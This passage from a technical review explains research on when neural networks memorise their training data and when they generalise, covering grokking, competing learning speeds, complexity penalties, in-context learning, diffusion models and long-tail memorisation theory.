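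The evidence for this view from modular addition is mixed. The circuits for different frequencies formed one after another, as expected if training searches for quick gains. But two or three often formed at almost the same time, which would be unlikely under such a search.

The order also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses networks without non-linear steps, where the task is a sum of patterns of different strengths. It shows that ordinary gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest pattern first, then the others in turn. Another method, which makes equal progress on every pattern, learns them all at the same time and completes the weakest first. The same network trained on the same data can therefore learn simple things first under one method but not under another.

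### Measuring the two speeds

Song and Ye measured how fast networks memorise and how fast they generalise, and asked whether the comparison predicts grokking. They trained two-layer transformers of many widths on division modulo ten primes between 97 and 139, with half of each table for training and ten random seeds for each combination. They defined two times:

- The memorising time is the number of epochs until a network reaches 99 per cent training accuracy on random labels that contain as many bits as the division answers.
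- The generalising time is the number of epochs until a network trained on division reaches 99 per cent accuracy on the unseen half of the table.

The first measurement captures storage alone. To compare networks, Song and Ye took their capacity estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter and calculated the share f of a network's capacity that the labels would fill. Across all primes and network sizes, memorising time fell roughly on a single curve:

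memorising time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs,

for f between about 0.02 and 0.51. The training answers for division modulo 113 contain about 43,300 bits. On this curve, a network with 550,000 parameters, which would use a tenth of its capacity, memorises that much in about 37 epochs. One with 110,000 parameters would use half of its capacity and take about 3,100 epochs. Generalising time also fell as networks grew, but more gently, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of parameters.

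The smallest networks learned neither the table nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalised with no delay, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise. In still larger ones, memorising became faster than generalising, and grokking began. Song and Ye located this onset at the smallest network for which all ten seeds fitted the training data before they generalised. They compared it with a predicted onset, the size at which the measured times for memorising and generalising cross. The ten primes fell in almost the same order by either size (rank correlation 0.988), but the actual onset typically came at about 32 per cent fewer parameters than predicted.

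Spare capacity is therefore not enough to produce grokking. By the capacity estimate, about 55,000 parameters could hold the answers for division modulo 113, but the laws that Song and Ye fitted to their measurements put the crossing at about 240,000. The crossing also predicted the onset of grokking better than the capacity estimate did.

Extrapolated beyond the data, the fitted laws predict that in very large networks memorising time levels off while generalising time keeps falling. The two curves should therefore cross a second time, and grokking should be consistent only at network sizes between the crossings. This range narrows as the prime, and with it the training set, grows. The laws imply that it closes at a prime of about 168, with a 95 per cent interval from 149 to 193. The range did narrow in the experiments, but five network sizes still grokked on every seed at primes of 173,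 181 and 191. No size did so at 193, 197 or 199, though some individual runs at 199 still generalised late.

Song and Ye state several limits. Their sample of ten primes is small, and they used the same ten observations both to fit and to assess their comparison with simpler predictors. The generalising time includes any memorising that happens along the way. The random-label data also had random inputs, so an equal number of bits need not mean equal difficulty. Changing the training settings shifts the gap between prediction and onset, so each set-up needs its own calibration. With varied weight decay, they could identify both the crossing and the onset in only 19 of 42 cases, and the onset was typically 63 per cent below the prediction. Results for different starting scales and depths were inconclusive.

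The team left dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network, active while recording training accuracy. Measuring without it would make memorising times 2 to 14 times shorter, which would move the crossing towards smaller networks. Some networks counted as grokking had a shortest delay of only two to five epochs, a very mild version of what Power and colleagues saw.

### More data or a wider network

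Kataria's study uses simple layered networks instead of transformers and varies the amount of data along with their width. It covers 384 combinations of task, width, data, learning rate and weight decay, for networks with two hidden layers and 100,000 to 960,000 parameters. Among the runs that generalised, the number of steps needed was roughly proportional to

width^(−0.27) × data^(−2.04) × (learning rate)^(−0.50) × (weight decay)^(−0.64).

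Doubling the share of the table used for training made generalisation about four times faster, while doubling the width made it only 1.2 times faster. The formula accounts for 73 per cent of the variation. It is based on one seed per combination and only three widths, and it excludes runs that had not generalised after 150,000 steps.

Song and Ye's results suggest a stronger effect of width. A transformer's parameter count grows roughly with the square of its width, so their law implies that doubling the width makes generalisation four to five times faster. But their measurements started from much smaller transformers, and the law comes from runs on half the table. Width may matter a lot when a network is barely large enough, and much less when it is larger.

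Kataria suggests that more data both strengthens the general rule and weakens the memorised solution. The time to generalise can't separate these effects. Lee and No (2026) tracked generalisation and memorisation in the same network in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*. They trained transformers to fill in a table of 36 numbers that scores how well two short strings of DNA letters match. To each table they added four random bits, which the network could only memorise.

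With few examples, accuracy on the tables and on the random bits rose at similar speeds. With more examples, the networks fitted the 36 numbers before the four bits, and memorising the bits took longer. Early in training, accuracy on the training tables roughly equalled accuracy on unseen tables plus accuracy on the random bits. The network was learning the rule and memorising at the same time, so "memorises first" refers to which process finishes first, not to separate stages.

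More data did not always speed up generalisation. Among networks with enough data to learn the DNA task, those given an intermediate amount learned it fastest, although three-digit multiplication showed no such slowdown. In a simpler task, So and colleagues found a possible reason. Each new cell in a row depends on whether its two neighbours differ, and neither neighbour alone predicts the answer, so learning half of the rule does not help. In a small sample, though, one neighbour will by chance be slightly predictive, which gives training a place to start. These chance correlations weaken as the sample grows. When the researchers deliberately added such biases to the training data, the networks generalised faster on unbiased test data.

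### Two circuits and one loss

Learning one solution also changes how fast the other can grow, because both depend on the same training loss. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, analysed this in a small transformer. Before training, they created K items and gave each a random label, plus or minus. Each input showed 100 items with their labels, then repeated one of them without its label. The network could memorise the K labels, or it could learn to find the matching item in the input and copy its label, which, unlike memorising, also works for new items.

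With far fewer than about 10,000 items, the networks memorised, and with far more they learned to copy. A shortage of capacity was not the reason, since the memorising part could fit 50,000 items. To explain the switch, Nguyen and Reddy simplified the network to two sub-circuits whose scores add up. The copying circuit has a strength β for finding the match and a strength w for passing on its label. Early in training they grow at the rates

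rate of w = (c/N) × (e^β − c₂w)

rate of β = (c/N) × w e^β.

Here N is the number of items shown, c₂ is a number between 0 and 1, and c is the average probability that the memorising circuit gives to the wrong label. At the start w is close to zero, so β barely moves. As w grows, β grows faster, which makes w grow faster too. This produces a long plateau followed by a sudden improvement, as expected for a rule with two parts.

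Memorising and copying compete through the factor c, which starts at about one half and falls as the network memorises. If memorising finishes first, c reaches zero and the copying circuit stops growing, because there is no loss left for it to reduce. If copying comes first, it removes most of the loss and memorising slows sharply.

The time to memorise grew as K^0.7, and the time to learn copying grew in proportion to N. The switch should therefore occur at a number of items proportional to N^1.43, and the exponent measured in the full transformer was 1.41. Close to the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, networks tended either to learn copying early or not to learn it within 450,000 updates. Nguyen and Reddy note that capacity may still matter in other networks, and that a large model may contain many sub-circuits with no clear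 line between memorising and generalising.

These networks had almost no weight decay. In grokking, a network learns the rule after it has finished memorising, and the equations suggest how weight decay could allow this. The copying circuit eventually forms, however slowly, as long as c stays above zero. Weight decay would keep c above zero by preventing complete confidence in memorised answers, provided that it was not strong enough to suppress the copying circuit as well. But when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the copying circuit more heavily than the memorising one, networks that had learned to copy gradually lost the ability and memorised instead.

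### What speed explains and what complexity explains

Learning speed explains which solution comes first, and complexity does not. Speed also explains why some networks with ample room to memorise the training data never go through a memorising stage, and why larger networks can be the ones that grok. The order can also be reversed. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, generalise first. As the training set grew, the time the models needed to produce good new images stayed the same, while the time at which they began to memorise grew in proportion to the size of the set. A large enough training set therefore leaves a long period in which stopping training gives a model that generalises. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*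 (2025) proves that large two-layer networks, from a suitable start, also overfit late, at times that grow with their width.

But a difference in learning speed from random weights does not explain why a network would leave a solution that already fits its training data. The clearest case is the ungrokking experiment of Varma and colleagues, in which networks that already computed the rule went back to memorising when trained on a smaller dataset, although memorising had no head start. A difference in norm between the two solutions at equal training loss explains the switch.

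A penalty on complexity may also have to act at the right time. Ali trained transformers to apply two permutations in a row and tested them on pairs that had not appeared together in training. For the same total weight decay, applying it in the middle of training gave 85 to 91 per cent accuracy on these pairs, while applying it at the start gave 10 to 15 per cent. A penalty that ends before the network has learned either solution can do little to favour one over the other. Applying it only in the last quarter of training also failed, but weight decay that strong kept accuracy low even when applied throughout, so the network may just have had no time to recover. On modular arithmetic the timing made no such difference, and well-chosen constant weight decay produced grokking five times faster than decay confined to one period.

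## When memorising gives the lower training loss

If the memorising and generalising solutions fit the training data equally well, any penalty on complexity favours the simpler one. Often, though, a network that has memorised the finite set of tasks or images in its training data can predict that data better than one that has learned the process behind it. The generalising solution then wins only if the complexity penalty outweighs the difference in training loss. That difference matters more the longer the network trains, so a network can generalise early in training and memorise later.

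### Two ways to predict the next ball

Suppose a network trains on draws from two urns. One holds 90 per cent red balls and 10 per cent blue, and the other holds the reverse. Each training example is a new series of draws from one urn, and the network has to predict the next ball.

A predictor that has stored both urns can use the first few draws to identify the urn. After three reds, it gives red a probability of 0.899, very close to the true 0.9. A predictor that allows for any mixture of colours uses only the counts, adding one to each, so it gives red a probability of 4/5. The first predictor has the lower training loss, but it does badly on a new urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls. After 52 reds and 48 blues, it assigns almost all its probability to the mostly red urn and still gives red a probability of 0.9, while the second predictor gives 0.52.

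This is a small case of in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its input without any change to its parameters. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied it with small transformers and three kinds of task:

- urns with 8 to 16 types of ball.
- linear regression, where the input shows pairs of x and y, and y is a weighted sum of the numbers in x plus some noise. Each task has its own hidden weights.
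- classification, where the network has to label an item that has already appeared in the input with its label, much as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiment.

In each setting, the team drew D tasks at random before training, with D between 4 and 4,096, and then generated new sequences from those tasks throughout training. The memorising predictor, M, averages the predictions of the D stored tasks, giving more weight to tasks that fit the input so far. M memorises the set of tasks, so it predicts new sequences from those tasks well but fails on new tasks. The generalising predictor, G, takes the same kind of weighted average over the whole range of tasks from which the team drew the D. For regression, G is ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared penalty on the weights.

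Wurgaft and colleagues then measured how far each network's predictions were from those of M and G, on a scale from 0 (the same as G) to 1 (the same as M). After a short early stage, nearly all the networks behaved like M, G or a mixture of the two.

### The odds of memorising

To predict the mixture, Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a learner that weighs two hypotheses, M and G. The derivation has three steps.

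1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of M against G are their odds before any data, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that M and G assign to the training data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.
2. An ideal learner that had seen N sequences would add N × ΔL to the log odds, where ΔL is the average loss of G minus that of M. Networks make less efficient use of their data. Their loss typically approaches its final level as A/n^α after n steps, and these amounts add up to a multiple of N^(1−α) over N steps. The team therefore replaces N with γN^(1−α).
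3. Before any data, a predictor with a description of K bits has a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exponent β allows for the difference between the length of a program and the difficulty of implementing it in a transformer.

The log odds of M against G are then

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β).

The predicted behaviour weights M by 1/(1 + e^(−η)) and G by the remainder. If α is 0 and both β and γ are 1, the formula is the two-part code applied to N sequences. More generally, dividing the formula by γN^(1−α) gives an expressivity-adjusted loss in which the penalty for complexity falls as training continues.

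The second step is the least rigorous. In the derivation, γ depends on the predictor's loss, which differs between M and G, but the team uses the same γ for both.

To estimate K, the researchers wrote each predictor as a short Python program. They removed comments and extra spaces, added any tables of numbers the program needed, and ran the result through four standard compressors, keeping the smallest file. M needs a table of all D tasks, so its file grows with D, while G's stays the same size. The estimate leaves out the software library that both programs use, so it doesn't reflect that some library operations may be much harder for a transformer than others.

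The team fitted the remaining parameters, α, β and γ, to the networks' predictions. For each combination of settings, they used 80 per cent of the pairs of N and D from 11 training runs and kept the rest for testing. The correlation between the formula's weight on M and the measured position between G and M was 0.99 for regression and urns, and 0.98 for classification. Removing any of the three parameters made the fit worse. Without β, for instance, the formula penalised complexity far more sharply than the networks did.

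This is an impressive fit for three parameters, but the researchers supply both predictors and their losses, so the parameters only have to determine when and how quickly a network shifts from one predictor to the other. The fit also doesn't show what in gradient descent penalises complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

The measure of complexity also failed in three conditions, all of them classification with 16-dimensional items and few tasks. The networks memorised, although the two programs had about the same compressed size and similar losses. Copying a label from the input is evidently harder for a transformer than the short Python program for it suggests. For these conditions, the team multiplied the size of G's program by five, which mostly corrected the fit.

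### When the crossover comes

The network is halfway between G and M when η is zero, which happens after

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)) steps.

The following numbers are invented to show how this works. Let G take 10,000 bits and let each stored task add 300 bits, so that M takes 40,000 bits with 100 tasks. Let α and β be 0.5 and γ be 1, and suppose that M's loss is lower by 0.2. The square roots of 40,000 and 10,000 are 200 and 100, so

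N* = (0.693 × 100 / 0.2)² ≈ 120,000 steps.

With 500 tasks, M takes 160,000 bits. The difference between the square roots is now 300, which alone would make the crossover nine times later. But 500 tasks also cover the range of possible tasks more densely, so M and G make more similar predictions. If this halves the difference in loss to 0.1, the crossover comes after about 4.3 million steps, 36 times later than with 100 tasks.

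The formula thus accounts for two effects that other researchers had found separately. With a moderate number of tasks, networks first generalise to new tasks and later lose the ability, which Aaditya Singh and colleagues had described in 2023 as transient in-context learning. The complexity penalty dominates early in training and favours G, but M's lower loss outweighs it as N grows. With many tasks, networks generalise throughout training. Allan Raventós and colleagues had found a task-diversity threshold in regression, a number of tasks above which trained networks behave like ridge regression. The formula implies that these networks would also memorise eventually, but too late in training for anyone to observe.

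Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold a network only gets closer to the generalising predictor, however long it trains. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks were still approaching both predictors after 100,000 steps, and were approaching the memorising one faster. This supports the idea of a very late crossover but doesn't show that one would occur.

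The team looked for late crossovers in the urn task, training for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. The crossover time grew faster than the number of urns, as predicted, but in these two cases the networks memorised more slowly than the formula implied. The learning rate fell gradually in these runs. With a constant rate, networks often stopped partway between G and M, whereas under the formula they should reach M. Lowering the rate helped in some runs, but in regression the benefit depended on details such as whether the warm-up lasted 500 steps or 5,000.

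Networks also memorised at higher numbers of tasks when Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feedforward layers, which process each position of the input separately. The formula could match this with a β that fell exponentially as width increased, so wider networks behave as if complexity carried a smaller penalty. In the invented example with 100 tasks, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the crossover from 120,000 steps to about 10,500.

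This fits Shah's expectation that extra room should mainly help memorising, in a setting where memorising also gives the lower training loss.

### The same trade-off in parameter space

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, reached a similar account from singular learning theory. They use the free energy formula, in which a solution's loss counts n times and its learning coefficient log n times, where n is the number of examples. A simple solution with the higher loss stays ahead of a complex one until

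log(n) / n < (difference in loss) / (difference in learning coefficient).

For example, if the loss differs by 0.01 and the coefficient by 50, the switch happens at about 55,000 examples. Halving the loss difference to 0.005 raises that to about 117,000.

The formula describes a Bayesian learner, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to training time by analogy. In the regression setting, they expected networks trained on few tasks to memorise them directly, because storing the tasks should be both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. With more tasks, ridge regression becomes the simpler solution but still has the higher loss, so networks should learn it first and then switch to memorising. With very many tasks, the difference in loss is so small that networks should stay with ridge regression throughout training.

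Their 2.65-million-parameter transformers followed this pattern. When they were trained on 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose as they memorised. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between.

Carroll and colleagues also estimated the learning coefficient of the trained networks. In networks that had memorised, it rose with the number of tasks and passed the value for ridge regression around the point where temporary generalisation began. These estimates are useful support because they come from the networks themselves, not from a Python program. However, the coefficient unexpectedly levelled off above 32 tasks. They suspect that these networks had only approximated the memorising predictor. They could not measure the coefficient for the ideal predictors because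 it depends on the architecture.

Their theory also implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually, but in practice it seems to persist above the threshold. The team lists limited capacity, too little training and a loss of the ability to keep learning as possible reasons, but does not settle on one.

### Two thresholds

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence for two separate thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the chance of each state depends only on the state before. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The team compared the networks with four predictors:

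| | From the frequency of each state | From pairs of neighbouring states |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising | Predicts each state as often as it has appeared so far | Predicts what has followed the current state so far |
| Memorising | Finds the stored chain with similar frequencies and uses its table | Finds the stored chain with similar transitions and uses its table |

All the networks began with the simplest predictor, at the top left. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then memorised, first using frequencies and then pairs. With more than 94, they switched abruptly to the generalising predictor based on pairs. Up to an estimated 7,000 chains, they later switched from this predictor to memorising. Above that number, the team expects the generalising predictor to last indefinitely.

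Of the two solutions based on pairs, the generalising one used a form of the induction circuit. The memorising one averaged information about all the pairs in the input into a summary that identified the chain, and a later layer used this summary to make predictions. When the researchers inserted the summary from a chain B sequence while the network was processing a chain A sequence, the network predicted according to B's table.

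Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to a race between memorising and generalising. The generalising circuit took about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising slowed as the number grew. At 94 chains, each of 64 runs that differed only in random seed either generalised early or still had not generalised after 50,000 steps.

They tested the race between memorising and generalising by changing the speed of each. Slowing the gradient to one part of the generalising circuit roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was reading, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. The second test is ambiguous, because a network given the chain's identity also needs less machinery to memorise. The first is better evidence, because it moved the threshold without changing the data or the architecture, so neither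 predictor became more or less complex. Complexity alone therefore cannot explain why networks generalise first in this task.

The second threshold seems to come from limited capacity. The time a network spent generalising before it memorised grew faster and faster with the number of chains. Gibson and colleagues fitted a curve to this growth that goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains that networks had memorised gave about 5,000. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns the summary into predictions cut the corresponding threshold by a factor of ten.

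This offers an answer to the question Carroll and colleagues left open, at least for Markov chains. Generalisation may last because the network cannot store all the tasks, even though storing them would lower the training loss. But the estimate is an extrapolation, and these networks' training loss was still falling slowly, so a very late crossover of the kind Wurgaft and colleagues describe remains possible.

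### Diffusion models and their training images

For diffusion models, the memorising solution always has the lowest possible training loss. In training, the experimenter adds random noise to an image, and the network has to recover the original. The error is the squared difference between the network's output and the original image.

The best guess for a noisy training image is a weighted average of all the training images. Leaving out the rescaling that most of these models apply to the image, the weight on training image i is proportional to

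exp(−(distance from the noisy image to image i)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the noise level. Take an "image" with a single pixel and two training examples, 0 and 1. If the noisy value is 0.6 and σ is 1, the two weights are almost equal, and the guess is 0.52. If σ is 0.1, the weight on 1 is about 22,000 times the weight on 0, so the guess is practically 1. As the network removes noise step by step to generate an image, the result therefore settles on one of the training images. A network that reached the minimum of its training loss would only ever reproduce its training set.

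Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, asked how large a model has to be for this to happen. They drew their data from a few round clusters in many dimensions. Each model was also a set of clusters, with centres that training could move, and its size was the number of centres. A model can represent the source of the data if it has as many centres as there are true clusters, and it can memorise the whole training set if it has one centre for each training point.

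They proposed that a trained model memorises when a model of the same size that simply stores some of the training points would have a lower training loss than the true source. With N training points, M stored points, d dimensions and clusters of variance v, the two losses exceed the minimum by about

d × v / (1 + sv) for the true source, and

C × (1 − M/N) × d × v for the stored points.

Here s is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and C is a constant between 1 and 2. The true source does slightly worse on every training point because it cannot tell exactly where in a cluster the point was. The other model is almost perfect on the points it has stored and poor on the rest. The two are equal when

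M / N = 1 − 1 / (C(1 + sv)).

For instance, with v = 1, s = 4 and C = 1, memorising gives the lower loss once the model can store 80 per cent of the training points.

In experiments by Buchanan and colleagues, trained models started to memorise when they had about four-fifths as many centres as there were training points. The four-fifths figure is weak evidence, because the researchers had fitted the importance of each noise level to match the observed transitions. Stronger evidence is that the model size needed to memorise grew in proportion to N, as predicted, and that the fitted rule also worked for combinations of settings left out of the fit. A similar transition occurred with simple synthetic images of coloured clothes.

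This rule compares training losses under a fixed limit on model size, with no penalty for complexity. The generalising solution has the lower loss only while the model is too small to store most of the data. A complexity penalty can still help a larger model. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) studied diffusion models on similar clustered data. Wide networks with light weight decay memorised much of a set of 3,200 examples, while a suitable width and stronger weight decay prevented this.

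Real image models can also avoid memorising because training stops before they start to. In the main experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, a network with 4 million parameters learned to generate small grey pictures of faces after about 100,000 steps, however many training images it had. It began to memorise after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. At about 330 images, memorising would begin just as the network learned to generate faces.

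Bonnaire and colleagues found that memorising still took longer with more images when they used the whole training set for every update. Each image then came up equally often whatever the size of the set, so the delay does not arise because the network sees each image less often. They attribute it to the exact minimiser, which changes abruptly between one training image and the next when there is little noise. Networks learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation to the minimiser is close to the true source of the images.

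Doubling the width of these networks halved both of these times. Wider networks therefore memorised sooner, but the number of images at which the two times coincide did not change, at least between 1 and 16 million parameters. In the in-context tasks, by contrast, greater width shifted the balance towards memorising.

Small training sets leave little time between the two stages. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that when a leading image model was trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, more than 90 per cent of its output reproduced training images, and that the share rose with longer training. With large sets, memorisation can be hard to reach. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports difficulty finding a CIFAR-10 set-up that first produced reasonable images and then memorised within a feasible amount of training. It conjectures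 that in most practical cases memorising takes longer than any reasonable training run. At 300 steps per image, a set of 100 million images would take 30 billion steps. However, that rate comes from plain gradient descent with momentum, and on synthetic data Bonnaire and colleagues found that Adam, the more usual optimiser, reached both stages in far fewer steps.

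## Language models that need both rules and facts

Many of the experiments so far compare a solution that stores its training data with one that computes a rule covering every new case. A language model has to do both to do well on new text. It can get "jumped" from a rule about past tenses, but it has to store "went" and the capital of France because they don't follow from a rule. The complexity argument assumes that the description of the generalising solution does not get longer as the training set grows, and that assumption fails for data like these.

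### Rare cases worth storing

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) treats each class in a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs labelled "bird", for example, show many species from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common, and many others are rare. Feldman assumes that a learner often can't predict a subpopulation's label until it has seen an example from that subpopulation.

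Some subpopulations will appear exactly once in a training set of n examples. If such a subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all cases, storing the label of its single example lowers the error on new cases by about 1/n. If it is far rarer, storing the label barely lowers it. The learner can't tell from one example how common the subpopulation is.

Suppose the training set has n = 1,000 examples. Half of all cases come from 500 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in 1,000, and the other half come from 500,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of one in a million. On average, about 184 of the more common subpopulations and 500 of the rarer ones appear exactly once in the training set. Storing all 684 labels covers about 18 per cent of new cases. Nearly all of that coverage comes from the 184, but the learner has to store the other 500 as well because it can't tell the two kinds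 apart.

Feldman proved that a learner's error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least

τ × (the expected number of single examples it gets wrong),

where τ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. In the example above, τ is 0.27/n. He also calculated it for a more realistic long tail, with 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. With 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/n and 17 per cent of the examples are single ones. A learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum, which is about 15 per cent with ten equally common classes.

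By the same reasoning, a learner may have to store wrong labels. If a subpopulation appears only once, its label is usually the best available guess, even though some of these labels are wrong. If it appears many times, the learner can identify a wrong label from the other examples, and storing that label can do harm.

Feldman counts a label as memorised if the network gets it right after training on that example but probably would not have without it. Memorising a label in this sense can still help the network on new cases from the same subpopulation, whereas a pure lookup table covers no new cases.

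A penalty on complexity can make generalisation worse. At the two-part rate, storing a label that follows no rule gives the same total of penalty and training loss as guessing it, just as it does for noise. With a heavier penalty, the learner drops the label, even though storing it would have helped on new data.

As evidence, Feldman points to networks trained with differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single example. On photographs of house numbers, these networks reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.8 per cent for the same networks without the limit. Private training can also lower accuracy in other ways, so this gap is only a rough measure of the value of memorising. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang offer more direct evidence. They estimated the influence of individual training images and found that some memorised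 images significantly improve accuracy on visually similar test images. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help with new combinations of them.

### When a model must keep most of its data

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks every sufficiently accurate learner must retain a large part of the training examples themselves, not just their labels, which are only a few bits each. The result applies to any training method and any kind of model.

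One of their tasks is a simplified form of predicting the next word. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits. A training example names the subpopulation and shows the beginning of its string, cut off at a random point, and the label is the next bit. A test example may stop at an earlier point, so a learner that has seen a string once has to keep everything it saw. In the version without errors in the strings, a model whose accuracy is within ε of the best possible must keep at least about

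(d + 1)/2 × (1 − H(2ε)) bits

for each string, where H is the binary entropy. With d = 1,000 and ε = 1 per cent, this is about 430 of the 500 bits that an example contains on average.

In the other task, most of the information the model keeps is useless. Each class fixes the values of some positions in a string of d bits and leaves the rest random. When d is 10,000, a few hundred fixed positions can be enough to identify the class. A learner that has seen only one example of a class can't tell which positions are fixed, so it has to retain information about the random ones too. When a constant fraction of the n training examples are the only ones of their class, an accurate model needs a number of bits proportional to n × d.

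With enough data, a far smaller model does equally well, because it only has to list the fixed positions and their values. The large model is the best the learner can do with the data it has.

Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, calculated how the amount of irrelevant information a model must retain shrinks as it sees more examples of a class. For classes with fixed positions, the amount falls about fourfold with each further example. For classes that form round clouds of points, it falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the number of examples. They expect something similar in language models, whose internal representations group related contexts into clusters, many with few training examples.

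That step is an analogy, not a proof about language models. Brown and colleagues also assume that the subpopulations are independent, which isn't true of language, though they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. Their theorem doesn't establish whether anyone could extract the stored data, but in experiments on artificial data they recovered on average more than 97 per cent of the bits of the single examples, using only the outputs of trained classifiers.

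### The Rules-and-Facts model

If a model needs both rules and facts, storing the facts might make it worse at the rules. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a case simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input is a list of d random numbers. The rule is that the label is the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers, with the same hidden weights for every input. Most training examples follow the rule, but a fraction ε are facts, whose labels are +1 or −1 at random. The learner isn't told which examples are facts.

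Half of the random labels agree with the rule by chance, so training data with 10 per cent facts look exactly like data with 5 per cent wrong labels. The two cases differ in how models are scored. Farné and colleagues test each model on new inputs, where it should follow the rule, and on the facts from its training set, where it should reproduce the labels it was trained on.

A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. A model with weights close to those of the rule gets about half the facts wrong, and in the settings studied, no strength of weight penalty gave low error on both tests.

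Kernel methods do better. They compare an input with every training example and add up the results, and some of them are equivalent to an infinitely wide network with a fixed random first layer. For this problem, a kernel's measure of similarity can be written as

aρ + bρ²,

where ρ is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With 10,000 input numbers, ρ is typically about 0.01 for two different inputs, so ρ² is about 0.0001. The squared term therefore matters almost only when the model sees a training input again. It gives each example a private store, while the linear term carries the rule. The earlier linear model with one signal and 10,000 irrelevant features works in much the same way.

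With squared-error loss, the model learns the rule best and also recalls every fact when the penalty on the weights is close to zero and

b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

This is 0.94 with 10 per cent facts and 5.3 with 50 per cent. Predictions on new inputs depend only on the sum of b and the weight penalty. If b is too small, the model needs a positive penalty to learn the rule well, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If b is too large, the model recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well than it could. The kernel for ReLU, a non-linear step that sets negative values to zero, has a ratio of only 0.36. With 10 per cent facts, a model using this kernel must therefore lose some recall to learn the rule as well as possible.

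When 10 per cent of the training examples were facts and there were about 2.2 examples per input number, the kernel methods' best error on the rule was 20.8 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for an ideal learner. The difference matters more as the data grow, because these methods eventually need four times as much data to halve their error, while the ideal learner needs only twice as much. This holds even with a penalty strong enough to make the model forget facts, so storing facts does not seem to slow them down. Farné and colleagues leave open whether a network that also trains its first layer could learn as fast as the ideal learner and still store the facts.

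One experiment tested trained networks on photographs. The rule was to distinguish cats from dogs, and the facts were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. With a fixed random first layer, the version that was best at distinguishing cats from dogs got a substantial share of the car labels wrong. With features learned by a four-layer network, the version that was best at this task still got every car label right. This test is easier than the mathematical model in one respect, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs, so the network has an obvious way to separate the facts from the rule.

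### Memories that use the rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied how small language models store exceptions to a rule. They trained transformers from scratch on two tasks and gave 5 per cent of the training examples wrong answers. One task was adding two four-digit numbers. The other was answering questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which requires the model to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. By the end of training, the models reproduced the wrong answers almost perfectly and almost always answered new questions correctly.

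The models learned the rule first. By step 4,000 of the addition task, they gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabelled training examples, although they had never seen those sums as answers. They began to memorise the wrong labels only after about step 5,000.

Even then, the models still computed the right answer internally. Du and colleagues measured which first digit each layer of the four-layer addition model favoured for the answer on the mislabelled examples. At an intermediate layer, this digit matched the correct sum about 50 per cent of the time and the memorised answer about 10 per cent of the time. One layer later, it matched the correct sum about 0 per cent of the time and the memorised answer about 100 per cent of the time.

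The researchers also traced which connections each kind of answer depended on. In the question task, the circuit for correct answers appeared to be a subset of the circuit for memorised ones. This overlap alone is weak evidence that the two share a calculation, since both circuits have to read the same words and produce the same kind of output. The stronger evidence is that removing the signal for the intermediate person (Drew, Adam's mentor in the example) also made the model worse at giving the memorised answer, which suggests it was not simply looking that answer up.

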